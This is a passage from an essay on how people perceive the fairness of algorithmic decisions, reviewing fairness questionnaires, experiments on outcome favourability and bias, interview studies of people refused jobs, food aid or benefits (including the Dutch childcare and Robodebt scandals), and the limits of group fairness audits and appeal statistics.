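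## How perceived fairness is measured and what experiments find

The people who complained about Amsterdam's model, the Apple Card and England's exam grades objected to a result, the facts behind it, or a customer service agent who could not explain it. Psychologists have categorized such complaints since the 1960s, mostly by studying workplaces. They measure perceived fairness by asking people to rate a decision or procedure. Researchers who study automated decisions have borrowed their categories and questions.

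### Turning justice into questions

Distributive justice is the fairness of an outcome. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams argued in 1965 that people judge it by comparing what they put in and got with what others put in and got. Procedural justice is the fairness of the method behind the decision. Interactional justice is the fairness of the explanation and respect a person receives. A woman refused by a bank might complain that she has always paid her debts, that the bank relied on an old record without asking her about it, or that its letter was curt and gave no reason. These complaints concern distributive, procedural and interactional justice respectively, and she could have any one of them without the others.

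The best-known questionnaire comes from the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt, who published it in 2001 after testing it on students and on employees of a car-parts manufacturer. It has 20 questions, and people answer each on a scale from one to five. Colquitt divided interactional justice into respect and information, so there are four sets of questions:

| Kind of justice | Questions | What they ask about |
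|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 4 | whether the outcome reflects the person's effort and contribution, and whether her performance justifies it |
| Procedural | 7 | whether she could express her views, whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased and based on accurate information, and whether she could appeal |
| Interpersonal | 4 | whether the person who carried out the procedure was polite and respectful |
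| Informational | 5 | whether that person was candid and gave a thorough, reasonable and timely explanation |

An audit of group statistics is relevant to very few of these questions, mainly the ones about consistency and bias. Although Adams's theory is about comparison with other people, Colquitt's distributive questions ask only whether a person got what her own work deserved. If someone reworded those questions for lending and asked the 160 people in the loan example who would have repaid but didn't get a loan, all 160 could truthfully give the lowest answer every time. Learning that the bank had refused the same share of repayers in another group would give them no reason to change their answers.

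The interpersonal questions are hard to use for automated decisions because they are about how a particular person behaved, and there may be nobody to rate if software makes the decision and sends the letter.

Research on algorithms often uses shorter measures of fairness. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, used a single question, "How fair or unfair is this outcome for you?", answered on a scale from one to seven. A single question is quick to answer and leaves people free to decide what fairness includes. But nobody can tell whether a low rating was about the result, the procedure or how the person was treated, and the words "for you" may lead some people to rate how much they liked the result.

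*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) measured perceived fairness by averaging six ratings. Four were about fairness, for example to job-seekers and to the employer. The other two were about whether the process would lead to great hiring decisions and whether it would make mistakes. People's answers to all six were very consistent, scoring 0.91 on a consistency measure with a maximum of 1. That makes the average reliable, but it also suggests that people don't separate how fair an algorithm is from how well it performs.

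In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, Szafran and Bach (2024) let people explain their ratings in their own words. In 2021, members of a German survey panel recruited by random sampling rated several hypothetical uses of AI and wrote 3,697 answers. Szafran and Bach sorted these into 23 topics under four headings: the human element in decisions, shortcomings of the data, the social effects of AI, and the properties of AI itself. Comparing error rates between groups can't resolve some of these concerns, such as whether a human should have taken part in the decision.

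According to Utz (2024), computer scientists have concentrated on discrimination between groups, while studies of perceived fairness mostly ask general questions or adapt questions about procedure and treatment. A system could therefore do well in a survey and badly in an audit because the two measure different things.

In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) present a new survey for use in Bangladesh, with Bangla and English side by side. People read about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, but not about loans, benefits or jobs. After each case they say whether they notice any unfairness, what harm or benefit they see, and what explanation or control they would expect. Rasel and colleagues had tried the survey on only 8 to 10 people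 and were still collecting answers when they published the paper, so there is no evidence yet that it measures perceived fairness reliably.

### Invented cases and personal results

Many experiments use vignettes, which are short invented cases. Researchers write versions of one text that differ by a sentence or two, randomly assign each reader a version, and compare the average answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers must come from the changed sentences.

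*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total, one about hiring and one about bail. Everyone read that an algorithm had learned from past human decisions and now scored job applicants or defendants. Some then read that it treated all groups alike, others that it favoured historically privileged groups, and others that it favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination. The text named no groups, so participants decided for themselves which groups it meant.

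Readers of every political leaning, race and gender approved of equal treatment and condemned the algorithm that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about the one that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals liked it as much as equal treatment, while conservatives disliked it as much as they disliked discrimination. In the bail experiment, racial minorities and the majority disagreed about it. Telling readers that hiring or bail decisions had been unjust to some groups made no difference.

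In vignette studies, people judging an algorithm from outside care about how it treats groups. These studies are inexpensive and harm nobody, but a reader with nothing at stake may answer more like an impartial judge than like an applicant.

In other experiments, participants receive a decision about themselves. Szafran and Bach describe one by Bedemariam and Wessel in which 282 people applied online for a paid task. Each was accepted or rejected, and believed that either a human resources employee or an AI system had made the decision. When asked about the procedure and how it had treated them, people favoured the human. They said a person could recognise qualities that an AI system would miss. Such experiments come closer to a real refusal, but the stakes have to be small, because researchers cannot ethically deprive people of a career or a home.

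### One's own result against bias towards groups

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues varied both participants' own results and the treatment of groups. The 579 participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers with a "Masters" qualification can take better-paid tasks, and participants read that the site was trying out a new algorithm to award it. Half of them saw error rates between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. The other half saw large gaps, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Participants then entered their worker ID and saw a message that they had passed or failed. The researchers assigned these results at random and explained this at the end.

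Failing lowered people's fairness ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and seeing biased error rates lowered them by 0.40. A person's own result therefore mattered more than two and a half times as much as bias against groups. For someone who had expected to pass, the researchers' statistical model gives these ratings:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates for all groups | 4.9 | 3.9 |
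| Very unequal error rates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

On these figures, people rate a biased algorithm that passed them as fairer than an unbiased one that failed them.

Researchers call this the effect of outcome favourability. It also appears outside experiments. In a survey of 209 people with court cases, cited by Wang and colleagues, those who got a favourable decision thought the court officials were fairer. One explanation is that people call whatever suits them fair. Another is that someone who had done good work and failed had reason to think the algorithm made mistakes, which would reasonably lower her rating. Most of the people who failed probably saw themselves in this position, since about 213 of the 287 had expected to pass.

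That cannot be the whole explanation, because among the people who had expected to fail, those who did fail still gave lower ratings than those who passed. Some people in this group may have expected to fail because they distrusted the algorithm, not because they doubted their work. One woman over 54 who had seen the biased error rates wrote that her age and sex both put her at a disadvantage.

The exact ratio between the two effects shouldn't be taken too seriously. Failing affected participants personally, while the bias appeared only in a small table of percentages that some may have forgotten by the time they gave their ratings. The table also didn't show whether the errors were undeserved passes or undeserved failures, so a group with more errors might have been getting more undeserved passes. Larger gaps or a clearer description could have had a bigger effect. Findings on the effect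 of favourable outcomes also vary, and Kim and colleagues mention research that found little or no effect.

Participants also read how the organisation had built and used the algorithm, including how much it published about the algorithm and whether staff reviewed the decisions. Together, these details explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Biased error rates lowered the algorithm's rating by about a point when an outside company had built it, but hardly at all when the organisation's own computer scientists had. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may assume an in-house team had a good reason for the unequal error rates. They tested many combinations of factors, so this difference may be due to chance.

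### When people prefer unequal figures

Even observers with no result of their own don't always want groups to come out equal. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an invented hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two races, called A and B. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A is 88% accurate, and a model trained only on patients of Race B is 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

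- one that is 88% accurate for both races
- one that is 83% accurate for both
- one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, or when the question did not give their accuracy, participants preferred systems that did equally well for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap.

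This preference seems strange, because a system that is 88% accurate for everyone is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The evidence that participants preferred the accuracy gap to this system is fairly weak, but there is clearer evidence that they preferred it to the 83% compromise, which is less accurate for Race A. Tong and colleagues think people treated the separate models' accuracy as a baseline and judged the final systems by how far they departed from it. Some participants may also have doubted that the hospital could raise accuracy for Race B by ten points, though the question asked them to assume that it had.

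The reason for the gap also mattered. When the hospital had three or twenty times as much data on Race A and its model for Race A was better, participants did not clearly prefer any of the three systems. They could have suspected that the model for Race B was worse only because nobody had collected enough data. When the model for Race A was worse despite the extra data, participants usually preferred to keep the gap, presumably because they thought cancer was harder to detect in Race A patients.

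Tong and colleagues recruited an unusual group of participants, through computer science mailing lists, graduate residences and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 gave up, and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as rushing or contradicting themselves. The remaining 85 were young, educated and mostly familiar with machine learning. They were also judging a diagnostic tool, and nobody in the example was turned away. Still, the study suggests that the public may not recognise parity as fairness. People may object when an organisation achieves equal figures by giving one group worse results, and they may accept a gap if they believe its cause is innocent.

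### Race and the person who loses out

Kim and colleagues tested whether it matters who loses out. They asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of a different race but similar age, gender, education and economic status. Participants then read nine cases in which they and their friend used the same automated system and one did worse, for example by getting a higher interest rate or a more expensive insurance policy. Half the participants always did worse than their friend, and the other half always did better.

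If people simply called fair whatever benefited them, everyone would have given lower ratings when they were the ones who lost out. The 162 people of colour did, by about half a point out of seven. The 442 white participants gave almost the same rating either way, and they trusted the system slightly *more* when it put them at a disadvantage. (The paper's abstract describes opposite patterns in the two groups, which is true of trust but not of fairness.)

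White participants thought that, in everyday life, their friend was more likely to lose out than they were. If they got the worse deal, they may have attributed it to chance, whereas a person of colour had more reason to see discrimination. This fits the idea that people judge a refusal partly by what they already know about who tends to be refused.

The result seems to conflict with what Wang and colleagues found, but the experiments involved different kinds of favorable outcomes. Workers who passed the Masters test did not see anyone else lose. The cases about friends always included a similar person who got a worse deal for no apparent reason, and ratings were generally low, averaging 3.1. People may enjoy an advantage less, or feel less able to call it fair, when a friend loses out.

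The study grouped all people of colour together, and 42% of them thought of a friend who was also not white. The cases were hypothetical, and the study measured fairness only with the question that included the words "for you".

### The same refusal from four interviewers

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) varied the appearance of a computer-generated job interviewer and gave every volunteer the same scripted rejection afterwards. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* that 220 volunteers from Britain, Germany and the US had a short practice interview for a customer support job at a made-up company. The interviewer was a lifelike avatar that could react to their answers and ask further questions. It was male or female and had light or dark skin, so it could match a volunteer's gender, skin colour, both or neither.

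Before the rejection, volunteers trusted the system whatever the avatar looked like. Afterwards, they were more likely to suspect bias if the avatar's skin colour differed from theirs. But volunteers who matched the avatar in only gender or only skin colour were more likely to think the rejection unfair than those who matched it in both or neither.

The researchers had not expected this result, and there were only about 55 volunteers for each kind of match, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone uses it to design avatars. Because nobody got the job, there were no successful applicants to compare with. But this also meant that all four groups had the same approval rate, zero, and the volunteers' opinions of the decision still depended on the face they saw.

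### Human and algorithmic deciders

A fair test of how people feel about algorithms must compare an algorithm with a human who makes the same decisions. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) made this comparison in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*. They showed 179 Mechanical Turk workers ten loan applicants based on the German Credit data. For each applicant, participants read the predicted chance of repayment and then learned the actual outcome. The only difference was that some participants were told the predictions came from a credit analyst, and others were told they came from a statistical model.

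Eight of the ten applicants repaid, but the predictions gave four of those eight only about a 5% chance of repaying. In one version, two of the four wrongly refused applicants were men and two were women. In the other, all four were women, so the predictions were wrong about every woman who repaid and right about every man.

Participants rated the predictions as less fair when they thought a model, rather than an analyst, had made them. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who thought an analyst had made the predictions would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. The difference was larger, about half a standard deviation, when participants said whether their own bank should use the model or the analyst.

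Participants rated the model about the same as the analyst until they saw the first mistake. Ratings of both then fell, but the model's fell further. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Someone who was refused a loan and is sure she would have repaid it is in the same position as these participants, because she believes she has seen the algorithm make a mistake.

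Participants gave the model with equal error rates for men and women about the same ratings as the analyst who wrongly refused every woman who would have repaid. With about 45 people in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that participants greatly preferred the model.

Mok and colleagues also conclude that people punish a model more than a human for biased mistakes, though the evidence for this is weaker. The gap in ratings after the first mistake was statistically significant only in the biased version, but the researchers needed to test whether the gaps in the two versions differed. It is also hard to see how anyone could have spotted a pattern after a single mistake.

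Other studies disagree about whether people prefer a human. Szafran and Bach summarise several:

| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 958 Dutch adults | AI and human decisions in general | they thought AI would be fairer |
| 196 people | a refused loan application | they thought automated decisions were fairer in the information they gave |
| 446 North Americans | selection of employees for a training course | they felt more respected when a human manager was involved |
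| 478 North Americans | medical diagnosis and allocation of treatment | they thought humans were more suitable |

A 2022 review by Christopher Starke and colleagues examined 58 papers on perceived algorithmic fairness and found no clear pattern. Some of the disagreement probably comes from asking about different kinds of justice. An algorithm can seem more consistent than a manager but less respectful, so it will tend to do better in studies that ask about consistency than in those that ask about respect. The Dutch survey asked people to imagine AI decisions in general, whereas Mok and colleagues showed participants mistakes. People may expect more fairness from a machine than from a human and be more disappointed when they don't get it.

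### Lower ratings but less outrage

People may think an algorithm's decisions are less fair than a human's and still be less angry when it discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to think the company legally liable. The researchers think this is because people don't believe an algorithm can be motivated by prejudice.

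*A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment on loans by Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder, psychologists at the University of Zurich. Their 310 participants, mostly Swiss students, read about a bank where either an employee or an AI system gave each applicant one to five stars, and only those with the most stars went on to the bank's credit specialists. An audit had found that applicants with foreign-sounding names got fewer stars than others with comparable finances. Participants rated their anger, outrage and disgust, and here too they felt less outrage at the AI system than at the employee.

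Half of the participants also read an explanation of the bias. For the AI system, the explanation was that the software had learned from decades of lending records, from a time when people with a migration background earned less. This made people even less angry at the system. Each participant read about both the employee and the AI system, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose and answered accordingly. The bank was also invented, which makes it easier to stay calm than if it were one's own.

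People can give a decision a low fairness rating without feeling much outrage. The rating is about the decision or how it was made, while outrage is usually directed at someone and is stronger when people think that person meant to do wrong. Someone can therefore think a model's refusals are less fair than a loan officer's and still be less angry about them, because software has no ill will.

This doesn't explain everything, because participants in the experiment by Mok and colleagues also judged bias, and they were harsher about the model than about the analyst. Twenty-four percent of the relevant written comments about the model mentioned unfairness to a group, compared with 9% of those about the analyst. Two people who saw the analyst wrongly refuse all the women praised the analyst as fair. These participants had to work out for themselves whether there was bias, and they may have given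 the human the benefit of the doubt. The Swiss students had no reason to do so, since an audit had already established the discrimination. If this is right, people are slower to blame a human than a model, but blame the human more once the discrimination is clear. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

People may also react differently when they are the ones an algorithm treats badly. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants in which people gave up some of their own money to punish an unfair machine. They punished unfair machines as often as unfair humans, even though losing money doesn't hurt a machine. Paying to punish is stronger evidence of a grievance than a survey answer, which costs nothing. But the equal rates of punishment don't prove that people were equally angry at both, since some may have wanted to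 make the outcome more equal or to register a protest.

A refused applicant may resent an automated refusal as much as one made by a person, but the people she complains to may be less outraged and less inclined to hold the bank responsible than if a person had refused her. A bank that truthfully explains that its system's bias comes from old records might reduce the public's anger without changing any of its decisions.

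### How far the ratings can be trusted

The Mechanical Turk workers got random results, and the volunteers interviewed by avatars all got the same rejection. This makes both experiments convincing tests of cause and effect, but it also means that nobody's result depended on how well they did. A real lender refuses some people who would have repaid and others who would have defaulted. Because neither experiment compared wrongful refusals with correct ones, neither can show whether people who deserved approval react differently from people who did not. Mok and colleagues did show participants which refusals were wrongful, but those participants were judging other people's loans.

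To fill this gap, researchers could give people a test with clear right answers, tell them their scores, and then have an algorithm wrongly reject some of those who passed. They could compare these people's ratings of the algorithm with those of people who failed. If the ratings were similar, a bank could learn very little from refused applicants' low ratings about how many of its refusals were mistakes.

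The participants also come from a narrow part of the world's population. Starke and colleagues found that the evidence came almost entirely from Western democracies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI in general, of which 28% covered the United States, 8% China and 6% India. Mechanical Turk workers and students are not typical Westerners either. They are used to online systems, and few of the students are likely to have much experience of being refused a mortgage or a welfare benefit. An effect may have the same direction in other countries, but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size, especially since Kim and colleagues found such different reactions among Americans of different races.

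People rate a decision process as much fairer when it favours them, which is a problem for any organisation that uses ratings to judge its own fairness. If a bank's applicants reacted like the workers who took the Masters test, fixing a large bias in its error rates would raise its average rating by 0.40 points. Approving 38 more of every 100 applicants, whether or not they would repay, would raise it by the same amount. A strict lender with equal error rates across groups could easily get lower ratings than a lenient one that discriminates.

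Wang and colleagues recommend that systems that rely on user feedback allow for this effect. The simplest way would be to compare approved applicants only with other approved applicants, and refused applicants with other refused ones. That works well for testing two versions of a refusal letter sent out at random, but less well for comparing thresholds. If the bank in the loan example lowered its threshold from 70% to 60%, people who scored 65% would get loans, and only those who scored 30% would still be refused. The refused applicants' ratings might then change because the bank had refused different people.

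## What people refused by automated systems report

Volunteers in the fairness experiments judged invented cases or experienced a small setback that the researchers had arranged. In interview studies, researchers ask people about jobs and benefits they needed. The interview studies are small, their participants volunteered, and in some cases a human official made the decision. Still, they show what people object to when they aren't given a rating scale.

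### Job seekers

Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 people for about an hour each in summer 2024. They recruited participants through mailing lists for users of screen readers (software that reads a page aloud), flyers on social media, and referrals from other participants.

The participants' main complaint was that software rejected them before any human saw their application. One said an applicant could be "gone in a second" for not using a certain word often enough, even if she was perfectly qualified. Others thought the software judged layout, formatting or images, which they could not see well enough to correct. One worried that the software would screen out everybody who doesn't drive, while a human reader might call them anyway.

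Several applicants had adapted by pasting job advertisements into a word-cloud generator to find the most frequent words, or by asking ChatGPT which keywords an employer's system would look for. One avoided AI altogether, hoping that employers would do the same.

Some of these experiences plainly hurt. The participant who described being gone in a second also said that her worth as a human seemed to depend on getting through "a series of automated gateways". But participants complained that the software could not assess what they were able to do and that nobody was there to hear them explain it, rather than that an employer thought them unreliable. Some of the evidence about rejection is second-hand. Seven of the 17 had permanent jobs or contract work, and four had not applied for anything in the past year, including one who complained that AI goes only by rules and keywords.

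A one-way interview is another common first step in hiring. The applicant records answers to set questions, with no interviewer present, and software may help assess the recording. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) spoke to 17 people who had each done two to seven of these interviews. They recruited through emails to student and alumni groups at 12 US universities, and 14 of the 17 were students. They also analysed about 3,400 posts and comments from Reddit forums about job hunting and the workplace.

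Job applicants assessed by automated video software complained mostly about the lack of response. One participant, who had read that the system used an advanced language model, said it still felt like "no one was listening". Another resented saying so much and getting only a generic thank-you. People did not know whether the software was scoring their eye contact or their smile, or whether a human would ever watch the video. Three non-native English speakers said the system transcribed their speech badly. Some Reddit users who never heard back suspected that the employer had only wanted recordings to train its software.

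Many participants did not object to AI itself. One would have taken "a smart bot over a rude recruiter any day". Ten of the 17 saw advantages, such as convenience or the same conditions for every applicant. Sakib and colleagues did not limit the study to people who had been rejected, so some of the complaints may come from people who got the job. The study is weak evidence that applicants feel distrusted. Its participants felt ignored and confused about the rules, and the distrust they described was mostly their own distrust of employers.

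### People refused food assistance

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had been refused at least once by the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main US food-aid scheme. They recruited the participants through a Reddit forum about the scheme. Nine had a university or professional degree, and on average the participants rated their digital skills highly, so they probably found the paperwork easier than many applicants do.

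Refusal letters were so vague that people applied again without knowing what to fix. Caseworkers interpreted the rules differently, for example on whether a loan from a relative counts as income. Applicants could not check how the office had calculated their benefit and were unsure of their right to appeal. They waited hours on the phone and days or weeks for a reply to an email, and sometimes had too little notice of a hearing. Hostile or suspicious caseworkers made some applicants feel like criminals. One participant said a caseworker had lied by recording tens of thousands of dollars in earnings in the participant's file.

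Human caseworkers, not an algorithm, refused these people, and the only AI in the study was a chatbot set up by the researchers to explain the rules. The interviews therefore show that bad letters and long phone queues are enough to cause most of the complaints people make about algorithms. Participants disagreed about whether software would be an improvement. The one who accused the caseworker of lying expected AI to be neutral, while another feared that it would refuse more people.

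Most of these complaints are about confusion and wasted time. Particular caseworkers caused the distrust, while supportive ones built trust. *Precarious Experiences* (2024), a British study, is similar. It draws on a survey and on interviews with people claiming Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age. Its claimants described frustration and anxiety about an online system, not about being refused by an algorithm.

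### People suspected of benefit fraud

The clearest accounts of distrust come from parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud, a scandal that Amsterdam's officials later hoped to avoid repeating. For *You have to talk with us, not about us*, Konaté and Pali (2023) interviewed five mothers. They first contacted parents who had already spoken publicly. One of these parents ran a Facebook group for affected parents and posted a request there, and four more women replied. The mothers said others found the subject too traumatic.

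According to NL Times (2020), which summarised a parliamentary inquiry, parents lost their allowance without any reason and had to repay what they had already received. Five mothers described sending proof of their innocence and hearing that it had never arrived. One took all her documents to the tax office with a woman from the daycare centre, and officials still said they had received nothing. When she told an official that she had three children to feed, the official replied, "from our tax cents?" All five believed that not having a typically Dutch name had counted against them. Three lost their homes, and one lost her job at a ministry.

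When asked whether she still trusted the government, one mother answered, "It's the government who doesn't trust its citizens!" This is strong evidence that she felt distrusted, but the question had already raised the subject of trust. The interviews also took place a few months after the government had resigned over the scandal, when everyone knew the parents had been right. Before that, another mother had assumed that the tax authority couldn't be wrong, so "it must be my fault". Official recognition didn't console the parents much. One cried when her first €10,000 arrived, because it confirmed that her misery had been for nothing.

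These women had been called fraudsters and lived with the consequences for years, so we can learn much less from their accounts about people whom a cautious bank refuses without accusing them of anything.

Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays many Danish benefits, uses algorithms to list recipients for fraud investigation. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines these checks. Amnesty held two focus groups with 12 disabled people and interviewed six women who had come to Denmark as refugees, finding participants through organisations that work with them. All the participants received benefits, but being flagged by an algorithm was not a condition for taking part. Amnesty had trouble finding people who would talk about being investigated, because they feared how the authorities might react.

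Computer Weekly reported that Stig Langvad, of the disability organisation that helped with the focus groups, compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of a gun". An article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes Really Single, an algorithm designed to predict whether people who claim extra payments for single people actually live alone. Its inputs include "unusual" living patterns, so a household that is odd for innocent reasons could attract attention. The agency replied to Amnesty that its use of personal data is "legally grounded".

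Langvad's remark about suspicion fits the idea of misplaced distrust well. But a neighbour's tip-off can start the same kind of investigation as an algorithm can, and a recipient may not know which started hers. The fear seems to be of the whole system of checks.

From 2016 to 2019, an automated scheme in Australia, widely known as Robodebt, sent people demands to repay benefit debts they did not owe. It affected more than half a million people. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that an official inquiry found the scheme had made victims feel like criminals. The inquiry's witnesses were not a representative sample, but the automated system was clearly at fault.

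### Borrowers

Interviews with people refused by lenders are hard to find, and researchers have been more interested in those who build and check the scores. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test for discrimination. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) is based on close observation of how people in Nairobi make credit scoring work. It mentions that borrowers change SIM cards or take out one digital loan to pay off another, but these are ways of managing existing debts, not responses to being refused.

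That leaves the letter from GH, the woman with the old overdraft default, and the Apple Card complaints, which came mostly from people used to better terms. There is therefore very little evidence from refused applicants for the prediction that they will resent a bank's distrust, although lending is the standard example in the theory. This may be partly because researchers can reach job seekers and benefit claimants through forums and charities, which people refused a loan mostly don't have.

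### Which complaints a group test could detect

Most of what people told the interviewers falls under five complaints.

| Complaint | Who made it | Could a group fairness test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | food-aid applicants, Dutch parents | No |
| Nobody to speak to | blind job seekers, one-way interviewees, food-aid applicants | No |
| Suspected without cause | Dutch parents, Danish benefit recipients, some food-aid applicants | Only if suspicion falls more heavily on one group |
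| Judged on irrelevant traits | blind job seekers, one-way interviewees | Only if the trait is more common in a group that the auditor can identify |
| Refused again and again | food-aid applicants, some job seekers | Not by testing one organisation at a time |

Group fairness tests compare decisions and outcomes, so they don't measure how an organisation explained a decision or whether anyone answered the phone. An auditor could compare how often each group received a proper explanation, but an organisation that explained nothing to anybody would pass that comparison.

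A fairness test could have caught part of the complaint about suspicion in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A comparison of wrongful flags by nationality would very likely have exposed this. But NL Times reported that officials also treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a form incorrectly. That rule would have passed the comparison if parents of every nationality had made mistakes equally often, but it would still have treated careless parents as suspects.

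A test for irrelevant traits depends on knowing who belongs to which group. If software marks down an unusual page layout, blind applicants will do worse, but an employer can measure this only if applicants disclose that they are blind. People have reasons not to disclose a disability. One of the one-way interviewees, who has ADHD, had stopped mentioning it because the adjustments employers offered either didn't work or counted against the applicant. The Danish agency told Amnesty that it held no demographic data on the people it assessed and that it overwrote its records of who had been classed as high-risk. Nobody outside the agency could test the algorithms, and if that is true, the agency couldn't either. Other traits, such as leaving out a keyword, may not correspond to any group an auditor would think to check.

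A single organisation can't easily see that others have refused the same person. Bommasani and colleagues could detect repeated refusal only because they had records from many employers, and 42 of the hiring models they studied screened applicants for more than one company. The food-aid applicants who reapplied had a simpler problem, because the same office refused them each time without telling them why.

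### What the interviews cannot show

Interviews can show that an experience exists but not how common it is, partly because the answer depends so much on where researchers look. When Sakib and colleagues sorted Reddit comments by theme, complaints of disrespect made up 44% of those in the antiwork forum and 10% of those in the hiring forum. Small samples can also miss an experience entirely. If one in ten applicants felt distrusted, a random sample of 17 would have about a one in six chance of including none of them.

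None of the interviewers could check whether the system in question met a fairness criterion, because they had only people's accounts of the decisions, and their participants had dealt with many different employers or offices. The Dutch system discriminated by nationality, so it wasn't statistically fair. These interviews alone therefore don't show that fair systems leave people feeling wronged. They do show which complaints people could also have about a fair system, because getting no reasons or having no one to talk to doesn't depend on how errors are spread between groups.

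Participants also often guessed that software had made the decision. One blind job seeker was "pretty sure" that employers used it, and an autistic Reddit user blamed AI for never getting past a particular kind of screening. They may well be right, but an applicant rejected five minutes after applying can't tell a language model from a simple filter that removes everyone without a driving licence. Conversely, some people who blame a rude recruiter or a slow office may have been turned down by a program they had never heard of, and they would not answer an advertisement for a study about AI.

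### Complaints, appeals and silence

Organisations could instead count complaints and appeals, which is cheap, covers everybody, and does not depend on who answers a researcher's email. But the count depends on what people are allowed to complain about. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) mentions two formal cases in the US: an age-discrimination claim over automatic rejection, settled in 2023, and a 2024 complaint alleging race and disability discrimination in a vendor's tests. The law forbids discrimination, but a job seeker whose only complaint is that nobody listened to her has no obvious place to send it. Official figures will therefore tend to include the grievances that a test comparing groups could detect and leave out the rest.

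Compensation can inflate the number of people counted as victims. In NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), unnamed sources say that the Dutch finance ministry paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials. If they are right, the number of people compensated considerably overstates the number wronged.

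More often, people who were wronged say nothing. The food-aid applicants were not sure they could appeal, the Danish recipients were afraid to talk, and the Dutch mother did not complain at first because she thought the tax authority must be right. Others lack proof. The Canberra Times describes a man named Taylor who escaped a false Robodebt demand because he could get payslips from an old job. His boss, who managed mental health programmes, said that not everyone had been able to stand up for themselves.

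Taylor also decided never to claim welfare again. The New Daily's *Robodebt victims told to borrow to pay* (2022) reported that the inquiry heard of people so traumatised that they refused to deal with the welfare agency even when they were fully entitled to payments. Because they don't claim, they are never refused and never appeal, so in the agency's statistics they look the same as people who no longer need help. Stigma can also stop people from claiming before they have ever been refused. Jo and colleagues cite research in which 27% of people who were probably eligible for food aid but didn't receive it gave stigma as a reason.

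Some silent people are content, or don't care enough to write a letter, but the figures don't show which ones. Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 3,000 of them wrongly. Its letters are hard to follow, so only one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals, along with one in fifty of the rest. That makes 440 appeals, and if the appeal panel always decides correctly, 68% of them succeed. The office can point out that only 4% of refused people appealed, and its critics can conclude from the success rate that most refusals are wrong, although only 30% are.

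If the office then wrote clearer letters, six in ten of the wrongly refused people and one in ten of the others might appeal. That would mean 2,500 appeals, nearly six times as many as before, although the office had made no more mistakes. If it were judged by its appeal rate, the office would look worse after improving its letters.

A benefits office can avoid relying only on appeals by also rechecking some refusals that nobody appealed. Reviewing a random 300 of 10,000 refusals would estimate the share that were wrong to within about 5 percentage points, whether or not the claimants had complained. A lender can't do the same, because it can't look up who would have repaid. It could still phone a random sample of the people it refused and ask them what they thought had happened.

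## When the sense of injustice is justified

A lender that phoned the people it had refused would hear angry complaints from some who would have defaulted, and nothing but resignation from some who would have repaid. To tell which complaints were justified, it would first have to know what it owed these people. The case for the refused person has three steps:

1. An organisation owes people some things however it treats everyone else.
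2. Group fairness criteria only compare how it treats different groups.
3. A rule can therefore meet all the criteria and still deny someone what the organisation owes her.

### What organisations owe regardless of comparisons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg as writing in 1974 that what a person is due is sometimes "determined independently of that of other people" and sometimes depends on her relations to them. A court that convicts an innocent man does him a noncomparative injustice, even if it convicts innocent people of every race equally often. If two people commit the same crime and one gets twice the other's sentence, the injustice is comparative, since either sentence might have been acceptable by itself.

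The second premise needs a small correction, because calibration also requires each score to match the actual repayment rate of the people who receive it, which is not a comparison between groups. But that rate covers all of them together, so it does not show which of them the bank misjudged.

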